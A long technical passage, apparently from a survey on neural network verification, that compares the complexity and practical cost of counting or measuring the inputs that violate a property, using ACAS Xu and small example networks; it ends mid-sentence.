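For 100 variables, the slope has 33 digits. That is short enough for the theory, but no trained network has weights that large. In float32, the ramp would be far narrower than the gap between neighbouring inputs. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it makes a method that is fast on every network unlikely, but methods could still be fast on many networks that engineers train.

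The ramps also show that estimating the volume share can be hard. The share is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² if no assignment satisfies the formula, and at least three times that bound if one does. A method that reliably estimated the share to within 50% could tell these cases apart and so solve 3-SAT. Steeper ramps widen the gap, so estimating the share to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Estimating a grid count to within a constant factor is also NP-hard, because the estimate must distinguish a count of zero from a count of one.

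Estimating the share of violating inputs to within a fixed number of percentage points is easy in both forms. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,500 random inputs give the share to within one percentage point with a probability of at least 95%, however many input variables the network has. But a sample of that size can't distinguish a share of one in a billion from zero.

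### Why an exact volume can be too long to write down

The volume problem is #P-hard but not in #P, because a #P function returns a whole number and a volume is usually a fraction. Multiplying the volume by a common denominator would help only if the denominator were reasonably short. In 1991 Jim Lawrence proved that for some polytopes, the exact volume is a fraction whose length grows exponentially with the length of the polytope's description. A grid count over n inputs with 1,001 values each, by contrast, has at most about 3n digits.

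Such long fractions are possible because a polytope with few sides can have a huge number of corners. A cube in n dimensions has 2n sides and 2ⁿ corners. The volume of a polytope equals a sum with terms for its corners, and adding fractions with different denominators tends to multiply the denominators. For example, 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/11 is 886/1155. For Lawrence's polytopes, any algorithm would need exponential time to write out the exact volume as a fraction.

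For this reason, theorists usually ask for the volume up to an additive error. Chistikov and colleagues report a result by Dyer and Frieze that this approximate problem is #P-complete for polytopes. They explain that "complete" is used loosely here to include problems that can be solved with a fixed number of calls to a #P function. The result is consistent with the easy sampling estimate above because the difficulty comes from very small errors, such as the 1/2ⁿ⁺² of the ramps, for which sampling would take exponentially many points.

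### Replacing a volume by a count of small cubes

Chistikov and colleagues turn this relation into an algorithm. They divide the region into small cubes, as in Dyer and Frieze's rule from the section on grid steps, and mark each cube that contains at least one point of the set they want to measure. They estimate the set's volume as the number of marked cubes times the volume of one cube. The error comes only from cubes that the set's boundary cuts, and the rule limits their total volume.

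With ten cells a side, 21 cells contain a point of the example network's triangle. Ten lie entirely inside the triangle, its slanted edge runs through five, and six touch that edge only at a corner. This equals the earlier grid count because a cell contains a violating point exactly when its lower left corner violates the property. The estimate is therefore again 0.21, while the true area is 0.125. With 1,000 cells a side, the estimate improves to 0.1258.

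To find the share of a network's input volume that violates the property, up to a small error, it is enough to test one point in each cube of a very fine grid and count the violations. The result can differ from a test of the whole cube only if the boundary of the violating region cuts that cube. An ACAS Xu network would require a grid of more than 2³⁰⁰ cubes a side, but each point is still a short solution that a computer can check with one run of the network, so the count belongs to #P.

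The small cubes convert a volume into a grid count, and the ramps convert a count over binary inputs into a volume. So for general networks with any number of inputs, the two forms are equally hard if a small error in the volume is acceptable.

Chistikov and colleagues estimate the number of marked cubes without visiting each one. They write each cube's position in bits and add random constraints, each requiring a random selection of those bits to have an even or odd sum. Each constraint removes about half of the cubes. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions, then looks for a marked cube among those left. If it usually finds one after m constraints but usually finds none after a few more, the number of marked cubes is roughly 2ᵐ.

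In the worked example, a version of the three-door Monty Hall puzzle, the algorithm repeated the test 62 times for each number of constraints. The solver still found enough solutions in 48 of the 62 trials with 12 constraints, but in only 21 with 13, so the algorithm stopped at 13.

The number of solver calls grows only polynomially, so estimating a grid count to within a chosen factor is not much harder than answering the kind of yes/no question verifiers already handle. Chistikov and colleagues recommend sampling when the share of violating inputs is substantial and random constraints when it is close to zero.

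### Polytopes are easier to measure than to search on a grid

The two forms are not equally hard for every kind of network. Any polytope, defined by the inequalities aⱼ · x ≤ bⱼ for j from 1 to m, is the violating set of a network with one hidden layer. The network computes

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max(0,\; a_j \cdot x - b_j),$$

and y ≤ 0 counts as a violation. No term is ever negative, so the sum is at most 0 only if every term is 0, which means that x satisfies all the inequalities.

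Over the real numbers, checking whether a convex polytope defined by linear inequalities is empty is linear programming and takes polynomial time. Computing its exact volume is still #P-hard, but Dyer, Frieze and Kannan proved that a randomised algorithm can approximate the volume to within any chosen factor in polynomial time. The method requires convexity, so Chistikov and colleagues couldn't use it for their own sets. The violating sets of most networks aren't convex either.

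On a grid, the same emptiness question is integer programming, which is NP-complete. Consider a network with three inputs whose violating set is

$$10.5 \;\le\; 3x_1 + 5x_2 + 7x_3 \;\le\; 11.5.$$

The network needs only two ReLU units. If each input can be any number from 0 to 1, one violating input is (1, 1, 3/7), where the weighted sum is 11, and the violating set fills 1/14 of the cube (about 7.1%). If the inputs are bits, the possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15, and none violates the property.

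Three binary inputs give only eight combinations. With 100 inputs and large weights, deciding whether any combination hits the target is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. A network with two ReLU units can be checked over the real numbers with at most four linear programs, but over bits the number of units hardly matters because the difficulty comes from the inputs. Approximating the grid count within any factor is also NP-hard here, since the estimate would reveal whether the count is zero.

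Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found a similar contrast in additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. When those functions are smooth curves, checking whether a feature is redundant takes polynomial time for continuous inputs but is coNP-complete for discrete ones, as hard as proving that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. They list computing the share of inputs that keep a model's prediction unchanged when some features are fixed as #P-complete for both kinds of input. This must be the looser sense of "complete", since a share of continuous inputs need not be a whole number. They state that for ordinary neural networks, unlike additive models, the kind of input doesn't change the complexity of the questions they studied.

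### Networks with few inputs

The hard cases so far have many inputs. With few inputs, one can list all the activation regions and treat each one separately. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that does this layer by layer:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. The w boundaries of a layer with w units cut a space with n dimensions into at most about wⁿ cells.
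2. Within each cell, the first layer is linear, so the units of the next layer also switch along flat boundaries. The algorithm cuts the cell along them and discards pieces without volume.
3. It repeats this for every hidden layer. For each final region, it stores the linear formula that the network computes there and the inequalities that define the region.

For a network with ℓ layers, including the output layer, the total time is

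$$w^{(\ell-1)\,n} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(N),$$

where N is the length of the network's description. If the number of inputs and layers is fixed, this is polynomial. The example network has one unit and two regions. The smallest networks that Marzari and colleagues tested have two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, for which the first factor is about a million. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, it is about 10⁵¹.

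Inside one linear region, the violating part is a polytope. When the number of inputs is fixed, the polytope's exact volume can be computed in polynomial time, and an algorithm Alexander Barvinok published in 1994 counts its grid points in polynomial time too. Both the count and the volume can therefore be computed exactly for small networks of this kind.

Froese and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than listing the regions, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the widely used assumption that every method for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. The number of inputs must then appear in the exponent of the running time, even for networks with one hidden layer. They prove this for the yes/no question of whether a network has an output above a threshold. It also holds for computing exact counts and volumes, because either one answers that question.

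The yes/no question is NP-hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that verification with one hidden layer and one output is hard for every input region that has an interior, even a plain box. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from complicated input regions.

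Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. The first layers of their network split the input into digits, and the remaining layers check whether those digits encode a solution to a logical formula. For example, with base 10 and the input 472, the first hidden layer compares the input with 100, 200 and so on up to 900. Four of these thresholds are at most 472, so the first digit is 4. The network then subtracts 400, and the next layer finds the 7 in the same way. Each comparison uses two ReLU units that form a ramp like the one in the volume proof.

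In this setting, counting violating grid points can be easier than measuring the continuous volume. If the input takes only 1,001 values, running the network 1,001 times gives the exact count, however deep the network is. Measuring the violating length over the continuous range remains NP-hard. But the grid count can be a poor substitute for the length, because a ten-digit version of the network distinguishes 10¹⁰ values and a 1,001-point grid skips almost all of them. Counting on a grid fine enough to include every value would be hard again.

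### Bit-exact networks

These results treat the network as a real-valued model, but some deployed networks are quantized, meaning they compute with fixed-width integers and round the results. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) point out in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that the 3-SAT proof also shows that verifying quantized networks is NP-hard. They then prove that verification is PSPACE-hard when the property is a bit-vector formula, which can refer to individual bits of the outputs. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP.

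The logic behind this result lets a formula state the width of its numbers in binary, so a short formula can describe numbers with millions of bits. A violating input is then no longer a short proof, so the argument that the problem is in NP fails.

An 8-bit network with an ordinary property, such as one output exceeding another, doesn't have this problem. Each input value takes eight bits, and one run of the program checks whether an input violates the property. Counting the violating inputs is therefore still in #P, as it is for float32 inputs. Rounding doesn't move the counting problem into a harder class, though results from Manino and colleagues suggest it can make tools for these networks much slower.

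### The results by setting

The last column of the table covers estimates within a constant factor of the true value. Random sampling can give estimates within a fixed number of percentage points in every row where a computer can quickly draw inputs and check each one.

| Form | Setting | Does any input violate? | Exact count or volume | Estimate within a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid count | Any ReLU network | NP-complete | #P-complete | NP-hard |
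| Volume | Any ReLU network | NP-complete | #P-hard, and the fraction can be exponentially long | NP-hard |
| Grid count | Violating set is one polytope, many inputs | NP-complete | #P-complete | NP-hard |
| Volume | Violating set is one polytope, many inputs | Polynomial time | #P-hard, and the fraction can be exponentially long | Polynomial time, randomised |
| Grid count | One input with few grid values, any depth | One run per value | One run per value | Unnecessary |
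| Volume | One input, any depth | NP-complete | At least NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Either | Fixed number of inputs and layers | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Unnecessary |
| Grid count | Quantized network with a bit-vector property | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |

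## Exact counts on a grid: when enumeration is feasible

The hardness results concern the worst case among networks of each size, so an exact count for a particular network can still take little computation. The amount depends mainly on the number of inputs, the number of values each input can take, and the number of violating points. An engineer can run the network on every grid point, use a solver to find the violating points one at a time, or split the region into boxes that are entirely violating or entirely safe.

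### Running every grid point

On the grid with step 0.1, the engineer can find the violations without a verifier by running the example network on all 121 points and counting the outputs that are at least 0. Each run takes five operations: two subtractions for 1 − x₁ − x₂, a comparison for ReLU, a subtraction for the constant 1/2, and a final comparison with 0. The count is 21, and finding it takes about 600 operations.

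If input i can take $v_i$ values, the cost is

$$\text{total operations} = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_n \times \text{operations per run}.$$

Running a network on one grid point takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000 weights, needs about 26,000 operations per point. Doubling the number of weights doubles the total number of operations for the grid, but adding a sixth input with 1,001 values multiplies it by 1,001.

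All brute-force times below are calculated from these totals at 2.24 million network runs a second, not measured. The rate comes from *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, in which Jia and Rinard (2021) ran 860,672 inputs through a network with five hidden layers of 50 units in 0.384 seconds. A network with seven hidden layers of 100 units, and nearly six times as many weights, took only 0.866 seconds. They attribute both times to a single processor core, but the larger network's time implies about 60 billion multiplications a second, roughly twice the theoretical peak for one core of that processor, so several cores may have shared the work.

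Brute-force enumeration also captures rounding in the deployed program if it runs that program on every grid point. Rounding can turn an input that meets the requirement into a violation. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes an input for which a small network outputs 2.745 in exact arithmetic, above the required minimum of 2.7, but 2.6867 in a 10-bit format.

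### Collecting violating points with a solver

When violations are rare, nearly all brute-force runs test safe points, while a solver can search for the violating ones directly. For the example network, the query sets x₁ = k₁/10 and x₂ = k₂/10, where k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and requires an output of at least 0. Suppose the solver returns k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 0. The engineer then adds the blocking constraint "k₁ ≠ 0 or k₂ ≠ 0", so the next call must return a different point, perhaps k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 2. The constraint "k₁ ≠ 3 or k₂ ≠ 2" blocks that point too. After 21 calls, every violating point has been blocked, and call 22 returns UNSAT.

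The number of calls is always one more than the number of violating grid points, regardless of the grid's size. The strip network from the section on grid steps has no violating points at step 0.1, so counting them takes one call.

The time each verifier call takes limits this method. Marzari and colleagues ran the verifier α-β-CROWN on the ACAS Xu property φ₂. It took about 8 seconds on each of three networks that violate the property, and 74 and 85 seconds on two that satisfy it. Collecting the roughly 4.9 × 10⁹ violating points calculated earlier for network 2_7 on the φ₂ grid with step 0.001 would take more than 1,200 years at 8 seconds each. Running the network on all 2.1 × 10¹¹ points of that grid would take about 26 hours, or somewhat longer because ACAS Xu networks have more weights than the network used to measure the speed.

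The 1,200-year estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that the blocking constraints don't slow the solver. Each constraint adds an "or", and the solver has to handle thousands of them at once. At 8 seconds a call, a day is enough for about 10,800 calls, so blocking suits counts of up to roughly 10,000. An engineer who doesn't know the count in advance can stop after a fixed number of calls and report the number of points found as a lower bound.

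Over real inputs, the procedure normally never ends. After the engineer blocks (0, 0), the solver can return (0.001, 0), then (0.0001, 0), and so on. Each constraint removes a single point, which has no area, so after a million calls the remaining violating set still covers 12.5% of the square. The procedure does end if the violating set consists of a few isolated points. With a threshold of 1/2, for example, the only violating input is (0, 0), so the second call returns UNSAT.

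Blocking a small neighbourhood around each point makes the procedure end, but the number of calls then means little because it depends on which points the solver returns. Suppose the violating inputs of a one-input network run from 0 to 0.5, and each constraint excludes everything within 0.1 of the point found. A solver that returns 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 covers the interval with three points. A solver that starts at 0 and always returns a point just beyond the blocked part needs five. Excluding the whole activation region around each point avoids this problem, because activation regions don't depend on the order of the search.

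### Splitting the region into boxes

The exact counter by Marzari and colleagues makes up to two verifier calls for each box. The first looks for a violating input. If there is none, the box is safe and adds nothing to the count. Otherwise, the second call looks for a safe input. If there is none, all the points in the box are violations. If both calls succeed, the counter halves the box and repeats the process on each half.

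On the example network's 11 × 11 grid, the whole region is mixed. Halving it along x₁ separates the 55 points with x₁ from 0.6 to 1, and one call proves that they are all safe. Halving the rest along x₂ separates another 30 safe points. The remaining 6 × 6 points include all 21 violations. If the counter keeps halving the longer side of each mixed box, it finds one violating box of 3 × 3 points, two of 2 × 2 and four single points, for a total of 9 + 8 + 4 = 21 violations. The whole count visits 31 boxes and makes 53 calls.

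The three methods compare as follows on finer grids for the example network. The splitting figures for the two finer grids are estimates.

| Method | Step 0.1 | Step 0.01 | Step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every point | 121 runs | 10,201 runs | 1,002,001 runs |
| Block each violating point | 22 calls | 1,327 calls | 125,752 calls |
| Split into boxes | 53 calls | about 500 calls | about 5,000 calls |

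Splitting grows more slowly because the counter halves only mixed boxes, and every mixed box contains part of the boundary between violating and safe inputs. With d inputs, a boundary cuts about C(1/s)ᵈ⁻¹ boxes of side s, where C depends on the boundary's size and shape. One round of halvings, one for each input, halves the side and multiplies the number of cut boxes by 2ᵈ⁻¹. Down to a grid step δ, and for two or more inputs, all rounds together therefore have at most

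$$C\left(\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)^{d-1}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2^{\,d-1}} + \tfrac{1}{4^{\,d-1}} + \dots\right) \;\le\; 2C\left(\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)^{d-1}$$

cut boxes. Every other box is a piece of a cut box, which adds a factor that depends on d but not on the step. For the example network, a step ten times finer therefore means about ten times as many boxes, while the number of grid points grows a hundredfold.

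The worst case is higher, and Marzari and colleagues' paper on enumerating safe regions puts the maximum number of splits at 2 to the power d·log(1/ε), where ε is the side of the smallest box. With base-2 logarithms, this is (1/ε)ᵈ, about the number of smallest boxes in the whole region. The counter comes near this limit only if the boundary runs through almost every part of the region.

Brute force needs about (1/δ)ᵈ runs, and splitting reduces the number of steps by a factor of roughly 1/δ. But each step is a verifier call instead of a single run, so splitting is faster only if a call takes less time than about 1/δ runs. With δ = 0.001, that is 1,000 runs, which take less than half a millisecond. A call to a complete verifier usually takes far longer.

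### Whether splitting needs a grid

Marzari and colleagues remark that a verifier for continuous values would make the grid unnecessary. This is true of the verifier calls, because such a verifier can prove that all the infinitely many points in a box are safe, or that all of them violate the property. But the counter still needs the grid to stop halving boxes. On a grid, the smallest box is a single point, which can't be mixed. On real inputs, the halving never ends if the boundary is slanted like the example network's.

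The worked example in their paper doesn't show this problem because its 1,250 safe grid points form a box, which three halvings are enough to isolate. The box has 25 values of one input and 50 of the other, and the later paper on safe regions lists a box of this size, [0, 0.24] × [0, 0.49], in its version of the example. A box-shaped safe set is close to the best case for this method, but ReLU networks generally have slanted boundaries.

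The algorithm in the paper on safe regions also splits continuous intervals. Marzari and colleagues explain that the process "could continue indefinitely in the worst case", so they stop it at a chosen precision. This is harmless for them because they want an underestimate of the safe area and can leave out the undecided boxes. For a count presented as exact, what counts as the result depends on the size of the smallest box. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* describes the exact counter as computing a ratio of volumes "with mathematical precision", but this is true only in the rare cases where the halving ends by itself, such as when a boundary runs parallel to an axis at exactly 1/2.

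A grid also limits the depth of the search. Corsi and colleagues, who used a similar tree of subdivided areas in 2020, noted that one can't know in advance how many subdivisions are needed. But on a grid with a step of 0.001 over a range from 0 to 1, ten halvings per input always suffice.

### Published timings and brute force

Marzari and colleagues ran the exact counter on a desktop computer with a verifier called BaB. It took 196 to 234 minutes on the three networks with two inputs, which had violation rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%. With five or ten inputs, it timed out after 24 hours.

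At their usual step of 0.001, two inputs give about a million grid points, which brute force would check in 0.45 seconds. The counter took 196 to 234 minutes, which is plausible if each verifier call took about a second, roughly twice as long as brute force needs for the whole grid. At that rate, it would have made two or three times the roughly 5,000 calls that the example network's triangle needs at this step.

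With five inputs, the grid has 10¹⁵ points and brute force would take 14 years. With ten inputs, it has 10³⁰ points and brute force would take 1.4 × 10¹⁶ years, about a million times the age of the universe. Hardware a thousand times as fast would reduce the five-input time to five days, but the ten-input case would still be infeasible. Splitting doesn't help with five inputs, because the boundary would pass through on the order of 10¹² boxes, which would take about 32,000 years at one second each.

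Property φ₂ is an exception among the five-input cases because its region is so narrow. Enumerating its grid would take a calculated 26 hours, which is close to the time limit that the exact counter exceeded. Brute force on a graphics card could plausibly produce the exact grid count in about four hours, roughly the time the randomised counter takes to produce an interval.

The published exact figures also need some caution, because they differ slightly between papers. The paper on safe regions lists two of the two-input networks again with the same running times, but its safe rates of 79.1% and 44.46% imply violation rates of 20.9% and 55.54%. The first paper reports 20.78% and 55.22%.

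A later version replaces separate verifier calls with computations on a graphics card. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, process all the boxes at one level of the tree in parallel. For each box, the program computes lower and upper bounds on the output and stores them as linear formulas in the inputs instead of plain numbers. This keeps the bounds tight but multiplies memory use by the number of network inputs. They also explain that clever search helps counting less than yes/no verification, because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample but a counter has to settle every box.

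| Network | Violation rate | Time on the graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 4.3, φ₂ | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| ACAS Xu 4.9, φ₂ | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| ACAS Xu 5.8, φ₂ | 2.2% | 4 h 35 min |
| Three robot navigation networks, 9 inputs | 20.88% to 27.98% | 3 h 12 min to 4 h 20 min |
| Robot navigation network, 13 inputs | 22.13% | 5 h 41 min |

The plain exact counter exceeded 24 hours on all seven networks. Among the three ACAS Xu networks, the one with the smallest violation rate took the longest, which is consistent with a method whose work depends on the boundary rather than the number of violating inputs. The rates for networks 4.3 and 4.9 lie inside the intervals that the randomised counter gave earlier, 1.3% to 3.61% and 0.10% to 2.61% respectively.

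The percentages for the navigation networks can't be exact counts on a grid with step 0.001. For the nine-input networks, the tested region would have about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ grid points, and a boundary that slants across all nine inputs would produce more than 10¹⁴ tiny mixed boxes. No graphics card could process those in four hours. The program must have stopped at larger boxes, so the percentages are best read as volume shares with a small undecided remainder.

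Marzari and colleagues also give a rough estimate of the running time without a graphics card. They assume five inputs, 12 halvings along each input and five seconds per box, and get 5 × 2¹² boxes, or 28 hours. But halving each of five inputs 12 times produces up to 2⁶⁰ smallest boxes, and a boundary cuts on the order of 2⁴⁸ of them. Those alone would take about 45 million years at five seconds each.

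In the same paper, sampling failed on a network with three inputs and a violation rate of 0.00012%, finding no violation in a million random inputs. At that rate, a million samples would contain 1.2 violations on average, with a 30% chance of containing none. Brute force would suit this network well, because a grid with step 0.001 has a billion points, takes 7.5 minutes to check and would contain about 1,200 violations, unless the violating set is thinner than the step.

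### Making the grid the network's true input set

In all these cases, the grid approximates inputs that vary continuously. Jia and Rinard remove the approximation by changing the network. They put a rounding layer q in front of a trained network f, so that the deployed network computes

$$f^{q}(x) = f(q(x)),$$

and q can only return values from a finite set S. To check a property, one runs f on each state that a reading in the property's region can round to. There are never more than |S| of them. The method doesn't depend on how the network works inside, and if the runs use the deployed program, its rounding errors are part of the result.

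ACAS Xu suits this method because its networks were originally a way of compressing a table. The designers computed scores for each advisory in a two-gigabyte lookup table, and 45 networks with a total size of 2.4 megabytes approximate it. Jia and Rinard round each input to the nearest value in such a table:

| Input | Values in the table |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 32, unevenly spaced from 0 to 56,000 feet |
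| Angle to the intruder | 41, evenly spaced |
| Intruder's heading | 41, evenly spaced |
| Own speed | 4 (50, 100, 150, 200) |
| Intruder's speed | 4 (50, 100, 150, 200) |

Their product is 860,672 states. Running all of them took 0.384 seconds for the small network and 0.866 seconds for the large one, and the stored outputs can be checked against any number of properties at once.

Jia and Rinard timed checks of one property, φ₉, which requires the advisory "strong left" when an intruder is close, even if the previous advisory was "weak right". Only 60 table states lie in its region, and running either network on them took 0.002 seconds. The verifier ReluVal, using several cores, took 0.622 seconds for the small network and 171 seconds for the large one.

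The count of 60 states appears to be too low. The region covers intruder angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, which include the table values −0.157 and −0.314. But a reading of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, just outside the region. Jia and Rinard's own definition covers such states, and including the third angle raises the count to 90. The extra states add negligible time, but anyone using the method should round the region before listing the states.

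The experiment also differs from the original ACAS Xu benchmark. The developers of the original networks couldn't release their training data for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard trained their own networks on tables from a related open-source system. The other properties concern inputs outside these tables. For example, φ₁ involves own speeds of at least 1,145 feet per second, but the tables end at 200.

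The rounding layer adds about 2% to the running time. Its effect on accuracy is harder to judge. The small network chose the same advisory as the table for 96.87% of the entries and the large one for 98.54%, but rounding leaves table entries unchanged, so these figures measure how well training worked. Between entries, rounding changes an own speed of 80 or 120 to 100, and the network gives the advisory for 100. Jia and Rinard argue that this is acceptable because the networks' designers found in earlier simulations that looking up the nearest table entry gave effective advisories.

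Rounding also changes the violating set. If the example network rounds both inputs to the nearest tenth, 21 of its 121 states violate the property. Each state then stands for a box of readings, 0.1 wide in the interior and 0.05 wide at the edges of the region. The boxes of the 21 violating states cover 15.25% of the square, compared with 12.5% for the original network. For continuous readings, 15.25% is the exact share of the volume that violates the property for the rounded network. A table with uneven spacing needs the same weighting by box size.

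### Enumerating whole flights

A property such as φ₉ concerns a single output, and a network can satisfy many such properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision. Bak and Tran extended rounding to the complete system, in which an advisory changes the aircraft's course and the new position determines the next advisory. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately.

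Instead of starting from all possible encounters, they worked backwards from collisions, which they define as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart. With positions in steps of 500 feet, speeds in steps of 100 feet per second and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees, the collisions fall into

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

groups. The factors are the positions, the two speeds, the heading, the five previous advisories, and whether the aircraft are changing their vertical separation.

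For each group, their program repeats these steps:

1. It computes exactly which positions one second earlier lead into the group under the given advisory.
2. It runs the networks on every rounded state among these positions.
3. It keeps the states for which a network really gives that advisory, and goes back another second from there.

If this leads back to an encounter that starts beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system has a collision. If no earlier states remain, the group is unreachable.

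The program usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the starting positions on the original system without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. When a replay doesn't confirm a collision, they halve the rounding steps and search again.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and finer steps, the program proved all 3.7 million groups safe in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. With own speeds from 950 to 1,000, it found a collision at 964.1 feet per second. They stress that the proof applies only to the system with rounding. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second.

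To compare their method with an earlier analysis of a simpler system, Bak and Tran fixed both speeds and proved 38,400 groups safe in 60.6 seconds. That run took about two processor-hours if all 128 virtual processors were busy. The earlier analysis took 227 processor-hours, even though its networks were smaller.

Random simulation did far worse. In encounters at equal altitude, 1.5 million simulations found about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, they found 0.07 on average, or about one collision per 21 million simulations. The grouping method, however, doesn't give the share of starting positions that lead to a collision, because it counts groups rather than positions.

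### Feasible and infeasible grids

The first step in choosing a method should be a single verifier call over the whole region. If it returns UNSAT, the count is zero on every grid, apart from rounding errors. For other cases, the table gives the calculated brute-force time at 2.24 million runs a second and the practical method for few and for many violations. "Few" means up to about 10,000, which would take a solver about a day at 8 seconds a call. Calls may take much longer on larger networks, and any call can time out.

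On a grid of 10¹⁵ points, 10,000 violations make up only 10⁻¹¹ of the points, so blocking suits only networks that are almost entirely safe. Splitting is not in the table because brute force is simpler on small grids, and on large ones splitting has to stop at boxes that contain many grid points, so it gives bounds on a volume instead of an exact count.

| Inputs | Values per input | Grid points | Time for brute force | Few violations | Many violations |
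|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,001 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 0.45 seconds | Brute force | Brute force |
| 3 | 1,001 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 7.5 minutes | Brute force | Brute force |
| 5 | 101 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 hours | Brute force | Brute force |
| 5, region of φ₂ | 51 to 1,001 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 26 hours | Either | Brute force |
| 5 | 1,001 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 14 years | Blocking | Brute force on hardware 1,000 times as fast |
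| 10 | 11 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 hours | Brute force | Brute force |
| 10 | 101 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 million years | Blocking | No exact count |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ years | Blocking | No exact count |
| 40 | 2 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 5.7 days | Blocking | Brute force on several machines |
| 784 (greyscale image) | 256 | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | Out of reach | Blocking | No exact count |

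## Exact and bounded volumes over continuous inputs

On continuous inputs, the example network's slanted edge always cuts through some box, however small the boxes get, so splitting into boxes never finishes. A program can instead divide the region along the network's own boundaries, which gives an exact volume, or it can stop splitting early and report a lower and an upper bound.

### Adding up activation regions

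A ReLU network is linear on each activation region, so the violating part of a region is a polytope whenever the property is a linear condition on the output. The exact procedure has three steps:

1. List the activation regions that overlap the property's input region.
2. In each one, write the output as a linear formula and add the violation condition to the inequalities that define the region.
3. Compute the volume of each resulting polytope and add up the volumes.

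The example network has one ReLU unit and therefore two regions. When the unit is on, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 and the output is 1/2 − x₁ − x₂. The condition y ≥ 0 then leaves the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/2, which has an area of 1/8. When the unit is off, the output is −1/2 and no input violates the property. The violating volume across both regions is therefore exactly 12.5%.

The strip network from the section on grid steps, y = 0.03 − |x₁ + x₂ − 0.45|, has two units. One is on when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.45 and the other when it is below 0.45. The violating parts of these two regions have areas of 0.01395 and 0.01305, which add up to 0.027, or 2.7%.

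### Listing the regions

An SMT solver can list the activation patterns that contain violations if the engineer adds a true/false variable for the state of each ReLU unit. For the example network, the solver might first return the violating input (0.1, 0.2), with the unit on. Blocking only that point would remove zero area, but blocking the pattern "unit on" removes the whole triangle of violating inputs, so the second call returns UNSAT. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so this loop always ends even though there are infinitely many inputs.

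The strip network needs four solver calls. On the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.45, both units have input zero. If the encoding treats a unit with input zero as on, this line has its own pattern, with both units on. The solver returns the line as a third violating pattern, which takes one more call but adds no area.

A program can also move from one region to the next without a general solver. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe such a method. Each region has a code with one bit per unit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and each bit corresponds to one linear inequality. For a network with one hidden layer, the program works as follows:

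1. It starts at any input in the region of interest and computes the code there.
2. For each unit, it reverses that unit's inequality, keeps the others, and uses a linear program to check whether any input satisfies them all. If one does, the flipped code belongs to a neighbouring region.
3. It puts the neighbours it has not yet seen in a queue, takes the next region from the queue and repeats step 2 until the queue is empty.

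In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units has 91 regions inside a square. The network has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible codes, but nearly all of them describe contradictory inequalities. Twenty lines can divide a plane into at most 211 pieces, and the square contains fewer because many of the lines cross outside it.

In a network with several layers, the second layer's inequalities depend on which first-layer units are on, so flipping a first-layer bit would also change the later inequalities. Xu and colleagues avoid this by defining neighbours within one first-layer region at a time and working through the layers in order. Their example with layers of 10 and 5 units has 20 first-layer regions, which the second layer divides into 41.

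They use the traversal to check properties, but each visit also yields the inequalities needed to calculate a volume. The traversal can stop at any time, and the sum of the volumes so far is then a lower bound. The amount of computation depends on how many unit boundaries cross the region of interest, so a small region can be feasible even if the network is too large to traverse completely.

The strip network shows an easy mistake to make when programming this traversal. Its two units switch on the same line, so crossing it changes two bits, and the traversal has to pass through the pattern that holds only on the line itself. A program that discards neighbours with zero area would stop after the first region and report about half of the true volume.

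### Measuring one polytope

The basic shape for exact volumes is the simplex, which has n + 1 corners in n dimensions: a triangle in two, a tetrahedron in three. If its corners are v₀, ..., vₙ, its volume is

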